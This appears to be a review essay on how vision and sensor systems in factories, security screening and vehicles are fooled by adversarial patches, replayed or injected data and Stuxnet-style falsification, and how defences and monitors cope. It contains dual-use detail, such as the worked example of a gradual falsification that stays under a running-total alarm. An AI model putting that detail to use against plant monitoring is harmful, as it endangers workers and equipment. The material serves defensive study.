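MVTec AD 2, a public collection of test images, shows the same products under several kinds of lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one method, MSFlow, scored 51.1% lower at locating defects when the lighting was mixed. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) found a much smaller loss in two versions of another detector, whose ability to separate good images from faulty ones fell by 1.72 and 5.07 percentage points under one change of lighting. Overexposed images slightly improved it. Each comparison used only 4 to 12 good images per product and lighting condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

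*Reproducing INP-Former* measured this ability with AUROC, the probability that a random faulty image gets a higher score than a random good one. It calculated AUROC separately for each kind of lighting, which can hide the fact that a threshold chosen under one light fails under another. Suppose that good parts score 0.2, faulty parts score 0.6 and the threshold is 0.4. If a new lamp adds 0.3 to every score, faulty parts still score higher than good ones, so AUROC remains perfect. But good parts now score 0.5, and the system rejects all of them.

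A sudden rise in every score is easy to notice. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) found that most anomaly detectors could be used to detect changes in imaging conditions. A plant could then pause automatic rejection and check the lamp. A change that lowered the scores of faulty parts would be more dangerous, because those parts could pass inspection and the only sign would be fewer rejects.

Simulated lighting changes are not a full substitute for real ones, so *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) makes no claim about real changes. It also notes that detectors with almost perfect scores on an older set of test images did worse on real production data.

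*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) defines an attack as a small change to the pixels that raises the score of a good part or lowers that of a faulty one. Raising the score would waste good products, and lowering it would let defects through. To test a system against printed patches, ISAGCA recommends sticking some on real parts during factory acceptance tests and varying the light, camera angle and conveyor speed. It cites field tests in which surrounding conditions cut the success of patches by up to 64%, but does not give the original success rate or the number of trials.

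### Objects that mislead an X-ray detector

*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a more detailed physical test of an attack on inspection, in this case luggage screening. An X-ray image depends mainly on an object's material and thickness, so a printed pattern would hardly show. The team therefore designed small metal objects shaped to confuse a detector looking for knives and scissors.

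The researchers optimised the shapes using a detector whose settings they knew. Then they printed 16 objects in iron, packed them near prohibited items without covering them, and made 80 images with a commercial scanner. They tested separately trained detectors on these images. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, for two of these detectors. DOAM is designed for X-ray images.

| Position of iron objects | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
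|---|---|---|
| No iron objects | 91.4 | 95.4 |
| Best position found | 33.2 | 24.7 |
| Best position, slightly moved and turned | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| Random position | 76.2 | 75.6 |

Position mattered a great deal. Luggage shifts as people carry it, so the last two rows are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Some of the effect may come from adding iron, whatever its shape. In edited images, objects without an optimised shape lowered average precision by 6 to 12 points, compared with 15 and 20 points for optimised objects placed at random in real bags.

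Average precision also exaggerates the danger, since it counts a knife labelled "scissors" as an error even though a security officer would open the bag either way. Liu and colleagues tried another version of the attack, meant to make items disappear. In edited images, this version made the detector miss more items (1,632 instead of 1,274), even though average precision was higher (38.8% instead of 23.1%).

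The researchers could not test the manufacturer's detection software because it was a trade secret. Their results show that the iron objects work on real X-ray images, but not that someone could use them to get a knife through an airport. An officer might also question a passenger carrying several oddly shaped pieces of iron.

Later X-ray detectors still miss items even when no one is attacking them. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) report 93.92% recall when their detector only had to decide whether an item was prohibited, so it missed about six in every 100 prohibited items. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) found that large and dense objects were easier to detect. This fits Liu and colleagues' results, in which the attack had little effect on laptops.

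Researchers have also attacked millimetre-wave imaging, which is used to screen passengers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), the attacker transmits a signal that corrupts the image itself. Methods that used machine learning to form the image generally resisted the attack better than classical ones, so replacing a learned method with a classical one does not always make a system safer.

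### Controlling a tank from pictures

When a camera measures a process, a controller acts on every reading, often without a person in between. Oyama, Messina and colleagues, in *Test Methods for Image-Based Information in Next-Generation Manufacturing*, simulated a tank whose controller read the liquid level from computer-generated pictures. A program searched each picture from the bottom up for the first pixel where the colour changed, then converted that pixel's height into a level. The controller opened the inlet further when the level was too low, and raised the liquid from 0.1 metres to its target of 0.4 metres in about two seconds.

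After four seconds, the researchers gave the program the very first picture again and again. The controller now received a reading of 0.1 metres, although the tank was at 0.4, and kept adding liquid. The paper's equation for the level h is

dh/dt = (u − c√h) / A,

where u is the inflow, c√h the outflow and A the area of the tank. With the researchers' settings, the false reading produces an inflow of about 0.18 cubic metres per second, against an outflow of 0.005. The area is 0.23 square metres, so the level rises by almost 0.8 metres per second. It would pass the top of the tank, at 0.52 metres, in about 0.15 seconds.

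Most real tanks fill far more slowly, which gives people and other sensors time to respond. But the controller worked as designed, and a camera that froze because of an ordinary fault would have the same effect as an attacker replaying an old picture. A float switch that closes the inlet at a fixed height, without using the camera or its computer, would prevent the overflow in either case.

The simulation was much simpler than a real plant, with black liquid against a plain green background. Even so, the lighting varied enough that the program had to accept two values each for red, green and blue to find the background. If a lamp in a plant dimmed by a few brightness levels, the background might no longer match and the program could misread the height of the liquid.

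When a conventional sensor suddenly stops giving sensible readings, operators have reason to suspect a fault. But a camera may briefly lose its reading in normal operation, for example when fog or a passing worker blocks its view. Oyama and colleagues warn that an attacker could take advantage of this by adding a believable obstruction to the image.

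## How can falsified sensor data hide danger, and how is it detected?

The simulated tank overflowed because its controller kept acting on an old picture. In a real plant, an operator might have seen the liquid rising on a screen, or an alarm might have sounded. An attacker who wants to cause damage usually has to defeat these safeguards too. Cary and Cebul (2020) explain in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that such an attack must disturb the process and also keep people from responding in time.

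False readings sent to a controller make the controller cause the harm, as they did in the tank. False readings on an operator's screen don't change the process, but they delay the operator who could stop it. An attacker could also black out the screens, but that would reveal the attack at once. Normal-looking values give the attacker more time, as long as they change believably when an operator adjusts a setting.

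False data can also keep an alarm or safety system from triggering. In 2017 attackers tried to take over the safety controllers of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. An error in their code put the safety system into its fail-safe state, which shut the plant down before they could do physical damage. Some protections, such as a mechanical relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, have no network connection, so such an attack can't reach them.

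### How Stuxnet hid the state of the centrifuges

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium used in reactors and weapons. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analyzed the code alongside details of the plant's equipment and found two separate attacks. The first raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, and a later, simpler one changed their speed.

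The early attack used the plant's protection system against it. Iran's centrifuges failed often, so engineers had designed the plant to keep running when they did. They arranged 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and when a centrifuge began to vibrate, three valves closed and isolated it from the rest. If several in the same stage were isolated, the pressure there rose. A sensor measured the rise, and the controller opened an exhaust valve to relieve it.

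Stuxnet placed itself between the controller's normal program and the real sensors and valves. It passed the true signals through until the attack began, then cut the program off from the equipment. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis of this early version by the computer-security company Symantec, says that the code closed valves, replayed normal values and blocked operators from changing the valves. A passage by Langner, reproduced in Quotables (2018), says the recording lasted 21 seconds and played in a constant loop.

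The control program and the operators therefore both relied on the false values, and any alarm that used the same values would have stayed silent. Real readings vary slightly at random, so an exact repeat every 21 seconds was a clue to anyone who checked for repetition.

The later attack also sent false reports to the control room. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, describe how the controller made the rotors spin far too fast and far too slowly while reporting that they were running normally. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* lists the motor-drive settings that the code changed. Some appear to control temperature warnings and responses to faults, so the attack may also have weakened the drives' own protection. Symantec warns that many of its descriptions of these settings may be wrong.

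Stuxnet's code is better evidence of what the attackers intended than of how much damage they did. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. The plant's poor reliability also made the attack harder to notice, because operators were used to seeing the grey dots that marked isolated centrifuges on their screens.

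According to The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013), nobody would ever have discovered the pressure attack without the later, less sophisticated version. If so, the small number of known attacks is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Accidents that look like replay attacks

A faulty sensor can do the same harm without an attacker. Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024) describes the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A tank's level gauge stuck, so the reading stayed flat while the petrol kept rising. A separate switch meant to stop the filling at a fixed height also failed. Petrol spilled from vents in the roof, and the fire that followed engulfed more than 20 tanks and injured more than 40 people.

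Three days later, a reservoir at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri overflowed and collapsed. The level sensors had come loose from their mounting and were reading too low, so the pumps kept running.

False data can also show a danger that does not exist. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, monitors around the Chernobyl nuclear plant reported radiation at 3 to 600 times the normal level. News reports and nuclear authorities attributed the rise to radioactive dust that Russian troops had stirred up. Control Global says the pattern was physically impossible and probably came from manipulated data, citing measurements from a second network of monitors. The case is less certain than Buncefield, where the faulty equipment is known.

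### Stop signs inserted in a car's video

An attacker who can reach the link between a camera and a computer can falsify the images without putting anything in the scene. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) tested this with a Kia Niro whose front camera sent images over a computer network to experimental driver-assistance software. They assumed the attacker had already broken into another device on the same network.

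Their program inserted stop signs and red traffic lights into the video. It could replace a whole frame, replace a strip covering less than a tenth of the frame, or add only a patch containing the sign, which left the surrounding scene almost unchanged. A sign detector recognised the false signs, but it stood in for the car's braking decision, so the experiment does not show that a production car would stop.

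Peri and Wool argue that more sensors would not prevent the attack, because cautious software brakes when any single sensor reports a danger with high confidence. Under that rule, each added sensor gives an attacker another way to cause a false stop.

The researchers first looked for signs of tampering in the video itself. Comparing the colours of consecutive frames revealed most whole-frame replacements. But when the attacker added only a patch, tests of colour and motion did no better than guessing on a collection of 1,000 varied driving videos.

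Their other defence has the camera change the width of each frame by a small random amount. A false frame with the wrong width stands out. If a false strip or patch has the wrong width, the sign in it comes out slanted and discoloured, and the sign detector usually fails to recognise it.

With eight possible widths, the monitor flagged 69% to 75% of false whole frames, depending on the driving conditions. With two widths, it flagged only 16% to 19%. Because the camera sometimes responds one frame late, the monitor accepts either of the last two widths it requested, which gives the attacker two chances to match. The theoretical rates, allowing for this, were 77% for eight widths and 25% for two, so the real system did somewhat worse.

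Missing a quarter of the false frames may still be acceptable. Peri and Wool estimate that the car would stop only if it detected the sign for at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 frames in a row at 20 frames a second. With eight widths, the longest run of undetected false frames would have lasted 0.2 seconds at that rate, although the camera recorded only five frames a second.

These results assume that the attacker has to guess the width. An attacker who could read the computer's request to the camera could match the width every time, as Peri and Wool acknowledge. They say an authenticated link would give fuller protection but would be considerably more complex.

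### Interference inside the camera

Authentication cannot help if the image is already wrong when it leaves the camera. In a CCD, a type of image sensor, the electric charge from every pixel travels through shared circuits before a single unit measures it. Radio waves can add to the charge on the way. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used this effect to brighten pixels without shining light on them.

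The researchers placed an industrial camera in a shielded box with a light and a cardboard carton with two barcodes on it. An antenna stood 3 cm from the camera. For each combination of camera settings, they took 500 frames with interference and 500 without, then counted how often a standard program read the barcodes.

Without interference, the program succeeded more than 99% of the time at most settings and about half the time at the darkest. With interference, its success rate fell to 1% at one setting. The interference had less effect at longer exposures, which increased the contrast between the black bars and the white background. In the researchers' example, a person would barely notice the added noise.

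In another test, the researchers made their group's logo appear in a dark image clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the words. They could not control where in the frame the logo appeared because they could not synchronise the signal with the camera.

The barcode test shows that interference can stop a machine from reading a label, which a warehouse would probably notice quickly. Replacing one valid barcode with another was not demonstrated. The distance was also very short, and at 50 cm the low-power transmitter had little effect. Köhler and colleagues expect stronger equipment to work from further away, but they did not test this.

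Two cameras with CMOS sensors, which measure the charge at each pixel, showed no reproducible effect. CMOS sensors have largely replaced CCDs in consumer products and cars, but some industrial, scientific and military cameras still use CCDs. Shielding helps only partly, because the camera still has to let in light.

### Detecting a false reading from the physics of the process

A false reading may look normal by itself but still be physically implausible. If a controller opens the inlet of a vessel, the level should rise. A monitor can predict the next reading from the last reading and the flow of liquid, then compare the prediction with the actual reading. The difference is called the residual, r. Engineers can base the prediction on physical equations or fit a model to past data from the plant.

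The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. Sensors are noisy, so the threshold has to be fairly high, and a smaller error can then continue indefinitely. Urbina and colleagues recommend tests that keep a running total, such as

S_next = max(0, S + |r| − b).

S starts at zero, and |r| is the size of the residual, ignoring its sign. The allowance b is slightly larger than the usual noise, so S tends to fall back to zero in normal operation. When S goes above a chosen limit, the monitor raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

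For a vessel with b = 0.5 cm and a limit of 5 cm, readings that each differ from their predictions by 2 cm add 1.5 cm apiece to S, and the fourth triggers the alarm. If each reading differs by only 0.4 cm, S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds.

The small residual is dangerous if the monitor bases each prediction on the last reading. Once a reading is false, the next prediction starts from the wrong level, and the attacker can add another 0.4 cm. After 100 readings the error reaches 40 cm, although no residual was larger than the noise.

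The monitor could instead start from a known level and predict later levels from the measured flows alone. The residuals would then be 0.4 cm, 0.8 cm, 1.2 cm and so on. The table shows S after each reading.

| Reading | Residual always 2 cm | 0.4 cm added each time, predicted from last reading | 0.4 cm added each time, predicted from flows alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
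| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6.0, alarm | 0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | | 0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | | 0 | 5.5, alarm |

Ignoring the level sensor detects the attack when the error is only 2.4 cm, but it can also cause false alarms, because a small constant error in the flow meter makes the prediction drift. A flow meter error that added 0.4 cm per reading would cause a false alarm at the same point. Plants therefore usually need some way to correct the prediction, and an attacker may be able to exploit that correction.

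The running total still limits how quickly a hidden error can grow. In this example, the residuals over 100 readings can add up to at most 55 cm without an alarm (the 5 cm limit plus 100 allowances of 0.5 cm). An error of that size might be harmless in a tall storage tank but disastrous in a small one. Urbina and colleagues therefore propose judging a monitor by the damage an undetected attack could do, weighed against the number of false alarms.

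Replayed data can pass these tests if the monitor checks only sensor readings, because the recording came from the real process and follows its usual patterns. A monitor that also receives the controller's commands is more likely to detect the replay. In Oyama and colleagues' simulated tank, the first replayed picture would have produced a residual of about 30 cm. But the tank overflowed almost at once, so the alarm would have had to close the inlet automatically.

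An automatic response to an alarm can cause harm if the alarm is false. Urbina and colleagues describe a simulated chemical plant whose controller ignored the sensors after an alarm and relied on predictions instead. Its designers had to check that a false alarm would not push the tank's pressure above the safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals.

Some attacks keep residuals too small to detect. In one study in the survey, false GPS signals changed a drone's position while every residual stayed below the threshold. If attackers control enough of the sensors and valves, they can make all the readings agree with the commands, and no calculation based on those readings will reveal the attack.

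### What authentication, a second sensor and test signals can catch

A digital signature lets the receiver check that a message came from a device holding a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show that the measurement is correct. Buncefield's stuck gauge could have validly signed every false reading, and so could the camera in Köhler and colleagues' box.

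A signature alone does not stop an attacker from replaying an old message, because its signature is still valid. The message also has to include a time or a counter that the receiver checks. Authentication would be more useful against counterfeit equipment. *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, an article by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that the manufacturer Yokogawa warned in 2014 about fake pressure and flow transmitters sold under its name. A counterfeit without the right key could not produce valid signatures, but industrial transmitters of this kind generally have no authentication.

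An independent sensor is most useful if it works on a different physical principle. A vessel might have a camera to watch the surface and a pressure gauge at the bottom to measure the weight of the liquid. Glare affects only the camera, and a change in the liquid's density affects only the pressure gauge. The two readings also have to travel by separate routes. The second device needs testing too, because the backup switch at Buncefield had failed without anyone noticing.

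When two sensors disagree, it may be unclear which one is right. The plant can stop if stopping is safe, or check both against a third sensor.

A test signal is a small, deliberate change with a predictable effect. For example, a controller might briefly open an inlet a little further and check that the liquid level rises. If it decides at random whether to add liquid in each of ten periods, and the effect is always clear, an old recording would match all ten decisions only about once in 1,024 tries.

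The test disturbs production, and Urbina and colleagues note that plant owners may dislike moving a process away from its best setting. It is less useful where conditions already vary constantly, as in a power station that follows changing demand. It also fails if the attacker sees the command and knows the process well enough to calculate the correct response.

Some tests for false data are specific to the type of sensor. A screen in a camera's view can show a changing random code, so old footage will contain the wrong one. This test would miss footage in which only part of the image was faked and the code was left visible. Köhler and colleagues suggest occasionally taking a frame with almost no exposure, which should be nearly black unless interference is adding charge. This uses up a frame each time and may not work in bright sunlight. A radar or laser scanner can stop transmitting at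 random moments, and any echo it receives during those pauses must be false.

The table compares how the remedies would work for a level sensor.

| Problem | Authenticated data | Independent sensor | Random test signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker replays old readings | Catches it if messages carry a time or counter | Catches it once the true level changes | Catches it |
| Attacker inserts new false readings on the network | Catches it | Catches it unless both sensors are falsified | Catches it unless the attacker can imitate the response |
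| Interference adds a constant error inside the sensor | Misses it | Catches it if the other sensor is unaffected | Usually misses it, because the reading still rises and falls correctly |
| Gauge sticks | Misses it | Catches it once the true level changes | Catches it |
| Attacker takes over the controller | Misses it if the controller signs the data | Catches it if the readings bypass the controller | Misses it if the controller also carries the test command |

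Authentication and an independent sensor work well together because authentication protects the link and the independent sensor can reveal an error made before the data was signed.

### Can network monitoring protect a sensor?

INCIBE argues that attackers can reach industrial sensors without going through the plant's network. Many specialists in industrial security, it says, think the network is the only route, which would make separate monitoring of the sensors unnecessary. INCIBE cites an experiment in which electromagnetic interference changed the output of temperature sensors. The false values were plausible, so the controllers acted on them. INCIBE concludes that a network monitor could not detect the error because it arose before the sensor converted its signal into network data.

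A monitor that checks only who is sending messages and whether they have the correct format cannot detect false sensor values in otherwise valid messages. One that compares the values with the physics of the process can detect some of them. For example, if interference made a large vessel appear to cool by 30 degrees in a second, the monitor could raise an alarm without identifying where the error began. It would probably not detect a slow change that stayed within the normal noise.

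Specialists who concentrate on the network also have a reasonable point about access, since a network intruder can be in another country, while Köhler and colleagues had to bring an antenna within centimetres of the camera. For many plants, keeping intruders off the network may therefore prevent more attacks than protecting every sensor from radio waves. Interference is a greater concern at plants that outsiders can easily approach.

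Detecting false data also depends on where the monitor is placed. In the later Stuxnet attack, the controller received the true state of the motor drives but sent false values to the control room, so a monitor on the control-room side would have received only those. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring the link between the controller and its sensors and valves.

Control Global recommends checking the sensors' raw electrical signals. It describes a large factory that collected these signals on a separate network and used machine learning to compare them with the operators' displays. More than half of the sensors were broken or badly calibrated, which the displays had not shown. The errors reduced net productivity by 3%. The factory is unnamed and may not be typical, but the example suggests that checking raw signals could pay for itself by finding ordinary faults, even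 if no attack occurs.

### Machine learning can help both sides

The factory used machine learning to detect bad readings, but an attacker could also use it to produce convincing false ones. Cary and Cebul explain that a model trained on a plant's data could generate false readings that make the controller slowly damage equipment or spoil products. These readings would not have to repeat, unlike Stuxnet's 21-second loop.

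If the plant also uses a learned detector, an attacker might adjust the false readings until the detector scores them as normal. Goodfellow's team similarly changed pixels to mislead an image classifier. An attacker could also use this method to trigger false alarms until operators stop taking alarms seriously.

Even without an attacker, false alarms are a problem for a monitor that runs constantly. If it checks one sensor every second and wrongly raises an alarm once in 100,000 checks, it will raise nearly one false alarm a day. With 1,000 sensors, it would raise more than 860 a day. An attacker would not need to add many more to make a real alarm easy to dismiss.

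Cary and Cebul based their 2020 argument on past attacks and laboratory research, so it shows which attacks are possible but not how common they are. They expected machine learning models of a plant to help mainly attackers who were already skilled, because attackers would still need to break in and understand the equipment.

An attacker also needs data to train on, so Cary and Cebul recommend protecting the historian, the database where many plants keep years of readings and commands. A random test signal makes old data less useful, because a recording cannot contain the response to a command the plant has not yet sent. But a good enough model could calculate that response from the command, so the plant would have to keep the test commands secret.

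## Which technical defences against fooled vision systems hold up?

Several defences make a vision system harder to fool, but each protects against only some kinds of change, and many of the practical ones fail when the attacker knows about them. Defences with a mathematical guarantee hold against any attacker who stays within a stated limit, but that limit is still small, typically one patch covering about 2% of the image or a change too faint to see.

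### Why many tests overstate protection

The simplest way to test a defence is to add it to a detector, use patches that fooled the detector without it, and count how many objects the detector now finds. This measures how well the defence works against existing patches. An attacker who knows about the defence can design a new patch that defeats both the defence and the detector, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

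One defence, LGS, smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because many adversarial patches resemble coloured noise. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, got round it by making smoothness one of the patch's design goals. Lohn judged in 2020 that attackers could easily defeat the defences of the time. Zheng's team found that adaptive attacks still bypass many newer defences, though not all to the same degree.

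### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a program repeatedly searches for a small change to a training image that raises the model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters to favour the correct label for the altered image. Each search targets the latest version of the model, so the attacks change as the model improves.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four strong classifiers trained against changes of up to 4 of 255 brightness levels in each pixel value. The best classifier correctly labelled 79.7% of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The weakest fell from 71.0% to 42.2%. These figures are more trustworthy than most because the defence is built into the model, which the attack targets directly.

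Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered photographs, 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design. The ordinary models were trained with an older method, so the gap to a well-trained modern model could be larger.

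Under attack, the same 30 models averaged 46.7% accuracy. Assuming an ordinary model fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally bad, adversarial training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of images were attacked. It would cause a factory camera that nobody attacks to make more mistakes. It might still be worthwhile for a targeting system, because an enemy would choose which images to attack.

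The protection is also narrow. The TNO researchers' overlay changed pixels by up to 8 levels, twice the limit in these tests, and a printed patch can change them by far more. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) instead trained the YOLOv10 detector on patches, designed new patches against the improved detector and repeated the process. Later versions of the detector performed better, but against still newer patches they recovered only part of their original performance.

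Adversarial training doesn't make a model categorise images as people do, either. Reznik's team used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four classifiers disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a garbage truck or a military plane. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be close to 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. Results from 17 other adversarially trained models are more informative, because those models played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

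### Finding a patch and removing it

Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and cleans the image before it reaches the detector. A program finds the area that looks like a patch and covers or repaints it.

Zheng and colleagues tested nine such defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches meant to hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 30.7%. The table gives the mean and lowest average precision, in per cent, for five of the defences. The last column describes separate tests in which the attacker knew the defence.

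| Defence | How it works | Mean | Lowest | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model finds unusual areas | 76.5 | 55.8 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | Large segmentation model finds areas that do not fit | 76.1 | 41.0 | Little affected |
| LGS | Smooths areas of sharp contrast | 71.6 | 29.6 | Bypassed by smoother patches |
| SAC | Segmentation model trained to outline patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
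| DIFFender | Generative model that uses random noise | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less affected than NutNet |

The lowest figure matters more than the mean if an attacker can try several patches and use the most effective one. PAD and NutNet look equally good on average, but PAD's worst result is 15 points lower.

PAD resisted adaptive attacks best, though perhaps partly because of the kind of attack used. Zheng and colleagues attribute its resistance to the difficulty of calculating gradients through its large segmentation model, but attackers don't always need gradients. Reznik's team made its pictures with a search that only compared the scores of many candidate images, and a similar search might find a patch that defeats PAD. PAD is also too slow for live video, taking about 30 seconds per image compared with about 0.07 seconds for NutNet.

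Patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, were harder for the defences to remove. Against one set, SAC left average precision unchanged at 73.5%, and DIFFender lowered it by 6 points. These patches were also weaker attacks, since a more conspicuous type cut the average precision of undefended detectors to 34%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the defences work poorly here because natural-looking patches differ from the ones they were trained to recognise.

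Retraining on a wider range of patches helped some defences more than others. Against one type of patch that was not in the new training data, SAC's average precision rose from 4% to 71%. Adyolo, a defence that trains a detector to recognise patches as well as people, improved only from 18% to 22%.

The team also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3 to 9 metres. Defences that had done well on edited images mostly worked on the photographs too, though detection was much worse when the patch faced the camera. PAD was an exception because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. Near a robot, such a defence could hide a person from the camera meant to protect them.

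Adversarial patches hide vehicles from drones partly by covering them. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud, 2024) tested patches pasted over a fifth of each vehicle's bounding box in aerial images. Plain grey patches hid 53% of the vehicles that seven detectors had found, and optimised patches hid 84%. A small network that repaints covered areas reduced the attack's success by about 30% and added about 4% to processing time. The detectors would still have missed more than half of the vehicles, roughly as many as with a grey patch.

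### Certified defences against patches

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a system's output stays the same for every input change within a stated limit. A defence certified against patches up to a given size covers every such patch, including ones nobody has designed yet, so defenders do not need to guess which one an attacker will try.

Many of these defences use masks. The system blanks out one rectangle of the image at a time, with the rectangles placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a tank "bus". With the patch masked, the label is "tank", and it stays "tank" wherever the system adds a second mask. If a copy is still labelled "bus" after the first mask, its label changes to "tank" when the second mask covers the patch, so the system rejects "bus". This is certain to work if the classifier labels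 the unpatched image "tank" under every pair of masks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that pass this check.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on ImageNet, using photographs 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, covering about 2% of the image. The table adds a result that *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports for its own defence.

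| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask, as claimed | 84.5% | 75.5% |

PatchCURE is a safer guide than CertMask to what masking can guarantee. CertMask uses only one round of masks and accepts a label that appears exactly as many times as there are masks covering the patch, which is six in this test. By the paper's formula, the system makes 1,176 masked copies, leaving the patch at least partly visible in 1,170. An attacker who made exactly six of those 1,170 copies agree on "bus" would create a tie with "tank". Lyu and colleagues' theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover a patch, which does not by itself rule out such a tie.

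A defence with a guarantee in testing may also be unable to certify its answers in use, because testers know which image is unpatched but a deployed system has only the image it receives. PatchCURE can restore the right label on a patched image, but cannot certify that it has done so. MRCert, which uses up to four masks, can do both. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 photographs with 32-pixel patches, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 24.8% of the images that fooled the base classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. PatchCURE restored more labels overall, 62.2% against MRCert's 49.0%. A certificate also assumes that the model would have labelled the unpatched image correctly, so if it would have mistaken a tank for a truck without a patch, the system may certify "truck".

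The guarantees weaken quickly as patches grow or multiply. Neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any image against two patches 48 pixels wide. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) measured how many labels an older defence, PatchGuard, must list to guarantee that the right one is included. For the median image, it needed one label for a 32-pixel patch but all 1,000 possible labels for an 80-pixel patch, which makes the guarantee useless. A car wrapped in printed film is even harder to defend against, because a mask large enough to cover the pattern also covers the car.

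Computing time is another limit. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, or about 2.4 seconds each. Certifying every frame from a camera running at ten frames a second would require about 24 such processors.

Detecting that a patch has changed a label is easier than recovering the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes HiCert, a defence that guarantees a warning if a patch changes the label. For patches covering 2% of the image, the guarantee applied to 70.1% or 73.6% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the classifier. A warning helps if someone can hold back the part or check the target, but not if the system has to act at once.

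Certified methods also exist for detectors, which have to find objects as well as label them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which compares the boxes from an ordinary detector with the output of a second model built to resist patches. If the second model finds an object that no box covers, a patch may be hiding it. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one patch, DetectorGuard reached an average precision of 68.5% with YOLOv3, against 87.4% for NutNet. But the patches in that test were not designed to defeat NutNet, which has no guarantee against patches that are.

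### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against small changes spread over the whole image. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change is slight compared with the noise, so it can change the labels of only a limited share of the copies.

The guaranteed radius is

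R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the typical size of the noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

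An attack's size, for comparison with R, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value in the image. If the size is below R, the winning label cannot change. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. With an R of 0.32, the guarantee therefore covers a change spread evenly over the image only up to 0.32 / 388, or about 0.0008, per value. That is about 0.2 of one step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

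A patch is far outside this limit. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a total of √3, or 1.73, more than five times R. The same change across a patch of 32 × 32 pixels totals about 55. A new camera angle alters values across the whole image. If they changed by a typical 13 levels each, the total would be about 20, or 60 times R. The label might stay the same after such changes, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

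The system also has to estimate pA from a limited number of noisy copies. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, that would show with 99.9% confidence that pA was above 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of about 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) are consistent with this limit. With the same σ, standard smoothing certified 69% of small images of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.

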